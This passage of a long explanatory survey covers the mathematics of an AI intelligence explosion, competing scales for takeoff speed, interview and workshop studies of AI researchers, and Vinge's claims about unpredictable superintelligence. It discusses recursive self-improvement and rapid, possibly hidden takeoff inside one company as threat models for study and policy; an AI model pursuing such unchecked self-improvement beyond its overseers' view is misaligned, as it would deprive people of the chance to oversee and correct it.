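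His reason is weaker than it looks, because doubly exponential growth also exceeds any finite limit, and in the table it passes most limits sooner. Finite resources would stop both kinds of growth, so we can't use them to decide which equation fits the years before growth stops.

Kurzweil also proposed a mechanism in which each member of a network benefits in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n × log n. Ord independently suggested something similar for AI researchers, whose individual contributions might rise slightly as their numbers grow. He concedes that only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential and singular growth. If researchers duplicate each other's work, or ideas become harder to find, the process could easily fall outside that range.

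A double exponential need not come from self-improvement. In another derivation, Kurzweil gets one by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially. The growth rate then rises because more money comes in from outside, and it would stop rising if spending stopped growing. The shape of a curve therefore doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself.

Economists already distinguish the two outcomes for economic output. In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek follow Aghion, Jones and Jones in using "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. Ord draws the same distinction and adds an argument that growth without a singularity is the normal outcome of a feedback loop.

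### Why steps matter

The standard equation assumes that AI benefits from each tiny improvement the instant it happens, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the speaker it is connected to. Each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the sound gets louder in steps. The steps are too short for most people to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

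Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes. Suppose the generation time is always one year, A starts at 1, and each trip adds A² to A. Under the continuous equation, A would reach infinity after exactly one year. In yearly steps, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. It would stay finite whatever the rule for how much each trip adds, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

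Improvement in steps falls far behind continuous improvement even before the continuous version becomes infinite. If the equation with r = 1.2 runs in three-month steps, A grows about 1,600-fold in seven years, compared with 137,000-fold when improvement is continuous. After seven years and nine months, the continuous version has become infinite, while the stepped version has reached about 9,400. The stepped version still grows faster than exponentially, so the threshold for acceleration doesn't change, but A never becomes infinite in finite time.

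### Ord's theorem

A singularity becomes possible again if the trips get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive trips round the loop, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on the amounts they add to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

He calls the requirement on the T's the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many stages. It requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. He calls the requirement on the ΔA's the boundlessness condition, which requires the gains to eventually exceed any limit.

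Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the trips take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is no singularity however much each trip adds, because their total length eventually exceeds any number of years. The total grows slowly, though, and takes more than 12,000 trips to pass ten years.

Growth can technically be singular and still be slow for decades. Suppose that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. All the trips together take about 101 years, and A becomes infinite at the end of them, but after 50 years it has gained only about 69.

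The theorem shows that a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly the trips get shorter, since the gain from each trip doesn't have to grow. This makes it important not to confuse generation time with doubling time. If every trip takes a year but produces 1 doubling, then 2, then 4, then 8, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. It approaches zero, but A is still finite at every date because there is only one trip a year.

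### Computers that speed up their own development

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the early computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a model in which each halving of the cost of computing takes less time than the one before. At the time, the cost was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial research capacity matched that of human computer scientists, their combined effort would cut this period to two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, who would make the cost fall faster still.

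Solomonoff supposed that, when this process began, enough machines to match all human computer scientists would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more machines, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down near that point, and instead estimated growth of at least 100-fold.

Ord reduces the model to its simplest form. Suppose that computers do all the research needed to double their own speed. The first doubling takes 24 months. Each doubling halves the time needed for the next, so the later ones take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. All the doublings together take 48 months.

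This only works if the doublings can become arbitrarily short. New chips take time to design, manufacture and install, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows how much the result depends on the shortest possible doubling.

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings by month 60 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 64-fold |
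| 3 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| 1 month | 18 | 262,144-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite since month 48 | Infinite |

With a three-month minimum, the doublings finish at months 24, 36, 42 and 45, and then every three months. Speed has grown only 32-fold by month 48, when the original model reaches infinity. But a one-month minimum still allows enormous growth by month 60, so ruling out a singularity gives little reassurance unless we know roughly how long the minimum is.

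In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If only people produce this knowledge, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, computer speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

Moravec thought that this was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the assumption. If computing power was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential. But if the number of computers also rose with knowledge, so that total power grew as its square, growth again reached infinity in a finite time. In Ord's simplified version, if the nth generation of machines were n² times as fast as the first, instead of each generation being twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations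 would be completed in about 39 months. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, there would be no singularity.

Hal Finney criticized these models at the time in a mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating more computers wastes some of the effort. Another contributor thought the bigger problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Both were good criticisms of equations that nobody had fitted to data on research. Later economic models allow for diminishing returns, but according to Ord they lost some of the earlier models' flexibility by assuming a power law.

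### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks that if generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. First, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Then, as AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once generation times are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate set by the speed of machines. Finally, AI approaches some limit on its capability and progress levels off.

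Suppose efficiency first doubles in 12 months and each further doubling takes 10 per cent less time, until doublings reach a minimum of one month. The acceleration lasts a little over nine years and produces 24 doublings, which multiply efficiency by nearly 17 million. After that, efficiency doubles once a month. Without the minimum, efficiency would reach infinity at the end of year ten.

Growth in this example is faster than exponential only in the middle of the process. It isn't super-exponential in the strict sense, because the percentage growth rate stops rising. "Explosion" could reasonably describe the acceleration, the machine-paced exponential growth or the whole sequence, so without clarification the word could refer to very different kinds of growth.

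The phases are plausible but don't follow from the theorem. Ord assumes that each trip multiplies capability by the same factor. If the gains shrank because the remaining ideas were harder to find, progress would slow even with very short trips. If the gains became larger, growth could keep accelerating after the trips stopped getting shorter.

The danger doesn't depend on which form the growth takes. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, people would have to deal with a decade's worth of progress every year.

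### Do all the loops share one generation time?

The theorem describes a single loop, but an AI company runs many loops at once. According to Ord, an agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

The argument against a singularity requires only some minimum delay before any improvement can contribute to the next one, so these loops can differ in length. Over any period shorter than this delay, progress depends only on what AI could do before the period began, which was finite. For the same reason, the argument holds when improvements arrive in a steady stream instead of distinct generations. Ord describes this case with an equation in which the current speed of progress depends on capability at an earlier time, and a fixed delay again rules out a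 singularity.

But the minimum delay could be too short to prevent growth that looks like a singularity. If the fastest loop takes one second, it can run 86,400 times a day. It is more useful to ask which loop can keep improving AI for long.

Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly when nothing else changes. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its scaffold might find some gains, but he thinks it is very unlikely to take off. Suppose a redesigned scaffold can make any model at most 50 per cent more useful, and each new model takes six months to train and is twice as capable as the last. After two years, four new models would give a 16-fold gain, or 24-fold with the best scaffold. The better scaffold is a useful gain, but the rate of growth still depends on how long a model takes to train.

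This assumption about technology is sensible for current systems, but it may not hold for others. A program that could understand and edit its own reasoning, like the one Lermen describes, might have a fast loop that could also change the part that matters most. If its edits kept producing substantial gains, the pace of improvement would no longer depend on the months it takes to train a new language model. The choice of what counts as the "self" therefore affects the mathematics as well as the definition.

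Generation time is also hard to measure. The time between product releases doesn't measure it, because a company can develop several models at once, just as babies are born every second although a human generation lasts decades. A shorter generation also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. A laboratory that improves its model by 1 per cent a week makes about the same progress as one that improves it by 14 per cent every three months.

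Defenders of the standard model do not appear to have published a direct reply to Ord, although he thanks Tom Davidson, who co-wrote some of the papers he criticizes, for discussing the work with him. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out less than three weeks later, still use a continuous model and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity. But they also treat a self-sustaining acceleration as notable in its own right, even if it is temporary. Ord's argument does not affect their test for that acceleration, but it does undermine the further claim that a strong enough loop leads to a singularity.

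### What a few years of data can show

Ord warns that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth is singular. The conditions for a singularity concern the whole future of the process, so slow growth now could give way to extreme growth later, and fast growth now could end. In the example with a one-month minimum, growth is identical to singular growth for more than nine years, so even perfect measurements during that time would not reveal the minimum.

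A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a quantity will become infinite in a finite time. Suppose that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, Ord notes, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is always finite. Many people familiar with the standard equation would wrongly conclude from the first three months that it would become infinite.

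Kurzweil's evidence has the same problem. He wrote in 2005 that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around the middle, and every year by then. He saw this as doubly exponential growth and rejected singular growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date. But his three rounded figures fit both about equally well, because they also lie roughly on a straight line, and growth is singular if the doubling time falls along a straight line to zero.

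Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against, but he thinks people should also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. For the reports to be comparable, the laboratories would have to measure from the start of work on an improvement until the improved model contributes to the next one, since release dates alone would be misleading.

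## Classifying the speed of takeoff and reading scenarios

A few years of data can't show whether growth will ever reach infinity, but governments and companies mostly need to know how much time they would have to react. People who call takeoff "fast" or "slow" are trying to estimate that time, but their scales measure different things, so the same hypothetical case can get very different answers.

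On 1 January, no AI system can match the best programmer at an AI company. By 31 March, one company's systems can do that programmer's job and the job of the best AI researcher, and have then become vastly better at research than any person. So far they have worked only inside the company, and world output is still growing at 3 per cent a year.

### Counting the months

According to AI Impacts' summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The example is moderate on this scale but slow in Yudkowsky's 2001 terms, where a slow takeoff lasts months or years. A three-week takeoff would fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

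Deciding when takeoff starts and ends is harder. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are usually ambiguous, and describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. By that description, takeoff in the example has hardly begun, since the systems have changed nothing outside the company. Depending on the criteria, the same three months could be a complete takeoff or the start of a long one.

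In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 per cent. In the example, takeoff might have started years before January, because AI that can't match the best programmer may still be able to do a fifth of the world's office work. It would also be incomplete at the end of March if the systems couldn't yet run a hospital or negotiate a contract.

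### Christiano's test

Christiano's 2018 test uses the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

The test is meant to show whether weaker AI will transform the world before very powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected that it would, because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and has nearly as much impact. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He thought the best opposing argument was that chimpanzees have had very little influence compared with humans, so AI slightly below some threshold might be of little use. But evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for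 their ability to do science, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI useful.

The example can't be classified until we know how output grows after March, because at 3 per cent a year output takes more than 23 years to double. If growth jumped to 20 per cent in April and stayed there, output would double in a little under four years, and the takeoff would be slow. If output instead doubled within the next year, the takeoff would be fast. Christiano defined fast takeoff as the negation of slow takeoff, so under a literal reading the takeoff would also be fast if growth stayed at 3 per cent forever. He presumably didn't mean that, but it shows that the test is only useful once growth has become extraordinary.

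AI can also fail the test for slow takeoff without any sudden jump. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI could grow steadily for years while it was too small a part of the economy to affect the total. A reply under the post, evidently by Christiano, calculates that if AI simply adds its output to what people produce, the boundary is at AI output growth of about threefold a year. The table assumes that human output grows at 3 per cent.

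| | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | 97% | 12% |
| Growth of total output over the previous four years | 119% | 26% |
| Verdict | Slow | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant rate in both columns. The second takeoff is "fast" only because AI goes from a negligible part of the economy to the largest part in about two years.

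In the same reply, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* had reported it as about one in three. Nearly all of the new probability is for worlds close to the boundary, and he gives less than 10 per cent to an abrupt leap. Two people could therefore both expect a "fast takeoff" while one imagines AI output growing fourfold a year and the other a superintelligence appearing over a weekend.

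Much of the argument under the post is about complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. If complementarity is strong, weaker AI is already valuable and affects the economy earlier. Christiano apparently replied that even a modest amount would slow takeoff considerably, and gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another contributor thinks that whatever AI still can't do will limit combined output so much that complementarity hardly matters. Better data on how much companies gain from partly automated work would help settle this.

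How a takeoff is classified may even depend on how accountants value AI research. If they priced a million AI researchers at a million dollars a year each, the company in the example would be producing a trillion dollars of research annually, or roughly 1 per cent of world output, but the figure might be zero if they counted only what the company sold.

### Growth thresholds

Some writers choose a growth rate and ask whether the economy has reached it. Nordhaus's 20 per cent and Davidson's 30 per cent are the best-known thresholds. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu refined this approach in 2024 with a definition that Cunningham quotes, which requires world output in a year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, because if a disaster cut output by a quarter and it returned to its old level the year after, it would grow by 33 per cent without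 passing its earlier peak.

The example meets none of these thresholds, and there are good economic reasons why it might not for some time. Trammell and Korinek argue that automating research speeds up a transformation of the economy but may not cause one on its own, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically. Charles Jones, writing in 2026, attributes the delay to "weak links", the tasks AI can't yet do that hold up everything else. He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

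Price indices could also hide part of the change. Suppose half of what people buy becomes 10 times cheaper to produce and the cost of the other half doesn't change. The whole basket now costs 55 per cent of what it did. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost 50 per cent. Output, measured by how many such baskets the economy could produce, would rise by 82 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second, although the technology in the second case is a thousand times better.

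Cotra's definition of transformative AI avoids some of these delays. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes the definition as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Since the definition depends on what would happen with full use, the systems in the example might meet it in March, before any customer had bought access. But nobody could confirm this, because nobody could observe an economy with such full use.

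Kokotajlo prefers Cotra's definition to waiting for output to double in a year, but his post argues against using output to define takeoff at all. He thinks people would probably lose the chance to influence how AI turns out well before growth accelerates. The example fits his worry because, by the end of March, the company has AI that nobody else can match, while economic output shows nothing unusual.

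### The milestones of AI 2027

Kokotajlo later helped to write a scenario that measures takeoff by what AI can do in a laboratory. He and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its milestones, which Cunningham quotes from the forecast that accompanies the scenario, describe AI in terms of jobs at an AI company:

- A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.
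- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researchers.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The time between milestones then measures the speed of takeoff. AI 2027 places the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within 2027. The example covers much of the same progress in a quarter of the time, so its takeoff is very fast on this scale.

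The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by many of the same people as AI 2027, defines a superhuman AI researcher more strictly. The system must work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, with 30 times as many agents, and the agents must be varied enough to match other top researchers with different skills. A system could therefore meet the AI 2027 definition but not the newer one, so comparing forecasts from the two requires checking which definition each forecast uses.

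The threshold for a superintelligent researcher depends on how we measure research ability. AI 2027 places this researcher above the superhuman one by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and the superhuman researcher. Suppose the median researcher produces 1 unit of research and the superhuman one produces 4. If we measure the gap by subtraction, it is 3, and the superintelligent researcher produces 10. If we measure it as a ratio, it is fourfold, and two further fourfold steps give 64. Forecasting when AI will pass this milestone therefore requires a scale of research ability, and such scales are as uncertain as those for intelligence.

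The table applies the main scales to the three months.

| Scale | What it measures | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Length of takeoff | Slow |
| Bostrom | Length of takeoff | Moderate |
| Davidson's 20 to 100 per cent | Time between two levels of ability | Possibly still running |
| Christiano's test | Doublings of world output | None yet |
| Nordhaus, Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth of world output | Threshold not reached |
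| AI 2027 | Time between research milestones | Very fast |

The scales can give different results in this way even when nobody is wrong about the facts. On the third of April, a headline saying takeoff has been "slow so far" could be correct by one scale and badly misleading by another.

### What rapid improvement does to a scenario

A scenario like AI 2027 follows one leading company through job-based milestones and describes its progress as a multiple of the old pace. These devices work well while AI improves gradually, but they give less information the faster it improves.

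The milestones start to merge because companies build models in steps. A new model that can do the jobs of both the best programmer and the best researcher passes two milestones at once, and a scenario's four milestones can become a single event in this way. The milestones could also come in an unexpected order, or a system might meet only part of one, for example by running experiments very well but choosing them badly.

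Researchers' jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Once AI writes the code, researchers spend their time on other work, which AI must also learn before it can replace them. A milestone therefore needs to specify which year's job it refers to. AI that can do everything researchers did in 2025 may be unable to do everything they do in 2027, so a forecast that omits the year could be right or wrong depending on which version of the job it means.

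Measuring progress in years causes more trouble. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if there is no software feedback loop, companies stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly than now.

A century of AI progress is much harder to imagine than a century of technological progress in general, which a reader can picture by comparing 1925 with 2025. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, it will multiply by about 10^40 in a century, and nobody knows whether algorithms that efficient are possible. Even short periods are hard to interpret, because estimates of the growth rate differ. Three years' worth of progress is a 16-fold gain at 2.5-fold a year, but a 1,000-fold gain at Ho's estimate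 of tenfold a year. And after AI has done most of the research for several years, nobody will know how fast people would have gone without it, and the earlier pace will reflect different work done with different tools.

When a scenario focuses on a leading company, even a short lead over rivals matters a great deal. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader starts to progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. This assumes that the leader's methods stay secret, but a few departing employees could quickly take them to the rival. A scenario also has to specify who can see the milestones. If the company keeps its best systems to itself, outsiders may not learn about a milestone until months after the company reaches it.

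### How much of the economy is in the loop

Whether research milestones and economic growth arrive together depends on what the feedback loop includes. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three cases in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and training data while the chips stay the same. In a chip technology explosion, AI also designs better chips. In a full industrial explosion, AI and robots also build more of everything AI needs, such as chip factories and power stations.

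The three months in the example could only be a software explosion, since nobody can build a chip factory that quickly. A software explosion could happen inside one company and might not show up in economic statistics. A company couldn't hide an industrial explosion, which would need land, machinery and the cooperation of many other firms, and would raise world output almost by definition. Christiano's test therefore works well for detecting an industrial explosion but poorly for a software one. One kind could also follow the other. If research sped up for a few months but further progress then took years because factories had to be built, the speed of takeoff would be different at each stage.

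Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate the first kind, assuming that AI has already fully automated AI research. They combine guesses about how much this speeds up research at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They run the calculation many times with different values and find a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would.

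They use "years of progress" to mean progress at the recent pace from better software and more computing power together. If software normally accounts for half of the total, software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of total progress. The result is a substantial acceleration, but probably less extreme than the example, in which AI goes from below the best programmer to far above the best researcher in three months.

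The limit on software is the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers set it by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and had others review the answers. One of the researchers conceded to a reader that the true uncertainty is much wider than their calculation allows, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Their 20 per cent could therefore easily be too low. The first assumption can make the figure too high, because it skips the years in which AI might automate most but not all research.

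### Why planners still use the scales

Defenders can reply that the scales are planning tools and were not designed as theories of intelligence. A government that takes three years to pass a law can see that it should prepare the law before technology starts to move ten times as fast, even without an exact definition of a year's progress.

The scales also put many scenarios in the same order, even though their labels differ. Suppose AI takes three weeks, three months or three years to pass the research milestones, and the economy follows after the same delay in each case. On every scale that can be used to classify these scenarios, the three-week takeoff ranks as at least as fast as the others.

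This defence works as long as research and the economy move together. It fails when one takeoff is faster in the laboratory and another is faster in the economy, because the ranking then depends on the scale. Planners can still choose a scale that fits their decision. A ministry of labour can learn a lot from economic measures, because it needs to know when AI will affect employment and output. An inspector of AI laboratories has to watch research milestones, because an inspection that waited for output to double would be years late.

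### What researchers told interviewers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what AI researchers expect. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

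Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of the research, and finally runs complete research projects. Their predictions diverged after that point. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven interviewees mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data.

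So most of these researchers accepted the mechanism, but many doubted the explosion. Exactly what they accepted is slightly unclear, because Field and colleagues give two versions of the definition they used. One describes exponential growth in AI capabilities, and the other describes explosive growth that goes "beyond our comprehension". By several measures AI already improves exponentially, so a researcher could easily agree with the first definition and reject the second.

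Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and some joined because they already believed in rapid progress. Their employers also need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These are reasons to discount both groups' views a little, but they don't show which group is right.

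Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If AI is slow to acquire that judgement, the AI 2027 milestone of a superhuman coder could arrive long before that of a superhuman researcher.

When asked what would change their minds, several interviewees named AI's ability to work alone for longer. One company researcher planned around METR's time horizon and expected it to reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings of about four months each, which would have been in the spring of 2027. If second-hand reports of METR's latest figures are right, models got there several months early. The world economy has not yet shown any change that Christiano's test would detect. Another interviewee, from a large technology company, wanted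 to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it hadn't trained on, which would test more directly what the sceptics think is missing.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether outsiders would see any of this. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. According to the paper's summary, however, 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Those who expected internal use pointed out that releasing the systems would help competitors and use up scarce chips. Those who expected release said that the companies need revenue, and one estimated that they have to raise "another $20 billion every year".

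These numbers come from 25 people, so they show a set of opinions but not how common each one is. About one invitation in seven led to an interview. Field and colleagues found some participants through personal contacts and others by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", which favours people who already take the subject seriously. They also looked for sceptics and asked participants to recommend people they disagreed with. One author developed the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviews into the categories counted in the charts.

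### Experts who can't settle it with data

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held over a day and a half in July 2025 for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed on how likely it was and even on whether progress would speed up or level off.

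Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of research, and its contribution rises from a 20 per cent boost to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the human pace. Each bottleneck gives way soon after it appears.
- *Fizzle.* AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to produce further gains, and capabilities level off early.
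- *Bottleneck.* AI automates some activities completely and others not at all. Progress depends on the ones that still need people.
- *Expanding pie.* Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI can't do. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central.

All four predict that AI will do more of a laboratory's work this year than last year, which is why Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance. Someone who expects an explosion can blame AI's failure at a task on a temporary fault in its tools, while someone who expects a plateau can answer every success by saying that companies have automated the easy tasks first. Both explanations are reasonable and sometimes true.

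The pictures do lead to different predictions, however. If the pie is expanding, researchers would keep moving into new kinds of work that resist automation, while in the bottleneck picture they would crowd into the same few tasks. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking such changes, along with how much companies spend on staff, computing and AI agents, and how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting a research strategy. They warn that evidence about the final stages may not appear until shortly before full automation. In the three-month example, a company that took quarterly measurements would miss the entire progression.

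Workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratory. Some found it obvious that AI capable of doing AI research would be good at nearly everything else. Others thought it would need large amounts of data from each new field, or would have to learn by slow trial and error. If the second group is right, there will be a delay between automated research and large effects on the world. The quiet economy in the example could then be a warning period that governments could use, provided somebody outside the company knew it had started.

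METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) found a similar disagreement among forecasters. It asked them to suppose that an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts surveyed thought it more likely than not that effective compute would grow three times as fast, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Even if forecasters agreed that AI had passed a milestone, they would evidently still disagree about how fast progress would then be.

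### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a warning with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens within weeks. If that means four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as before. The group also estimates that once AI reaches expert level in research, a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

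The second figure describes an amount of labour, not a speed. The authors list limited computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating the work among the things that could prevent an explosion. Olson writes that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but later reports that the authors consider one far from certain.

The authors include people who direct research at the companies they are warning about. This gives them better information than almost anyone else, but also an interest in having others see their products as powerful. Yet they ask for measures that would constrain those companies: mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause some of the work. They want these in place early because once an explosion begins, they write, "the window for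 action may close".

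## Describing what the process would produce

A forecaster could correctly predict exactly how fast AI will improve and still be unable to say what the improved AI will be like, which is what most people want to know. Some writers believe that nobody could describe it, because people lack the concepts they would need.

Vinge made this claim in 1993, when he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Another version of the text, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models", which is slightly milder because people who discard old models may find new ones. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. When they extrapolated carefully, they met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but by 1993 even an interplanetary civilization seemed to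 lie beyond the wall.

### Prediction and understanding

In his sentence, Vinge claims both that people can't predict what will happen after the singularity and that they couldn't understand it even if they watched it happen. Either claim can be true without the other. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere but can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day three months from now. A dog can predict that its owner will leave at eight without understanding what a job is.

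Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. People could follow any of its thoughts given time, but they couldn't keep up, so its actions would often surprise them. A "strongly" superhuman mind is different in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

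Only strong superhumanity threatens our ability to understand what the process would produce. Vinge noted that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind. Much of the mathematics still is, because models in which only the amount of AI labour explodes describe weak superhumanity, however fast that amount grows.

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) compares asking what a superintelligence would do to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. The answer seems to him, at least at first, "utterly unknowable".

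Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had debated a similar analogy on a mailing list. Hal Finney pointed out that insects deal with humans quite successfully while understanding nothing about them. A butterfly that avoids all large animals will also avoid people who want to catch it, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people. He concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about a far greater intelligence.

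Finney's point is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be predicted. But insects acquired their habits through natural selection, over many generations in which those with worse habits tended to die. People would have to make their predictions without such a long process of trial and error.

Vinge joined the debate and restated his claim more cautiously. He said superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which allows for some understanding. He said this left the form of the posthuman world completely open. Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He had a point, because Vinge's claim included no prediction about the form of the posthuman world that could turn out to be wrong.

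Vinge had been more specific in 1993. He expected minds to be able to copy and merge parts of themselves, and thought the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", since that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds. He was describing, in some detail, an era that supposedly could not be described. This suggests that people can sometimes explain why a concept would fail without having another to replace it.

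### Three levels of outcome

The working group that had trouble defining recursive self-improvement (RSI) in October 2026 disagreed even more about what RSI would produce. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for going ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others, all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

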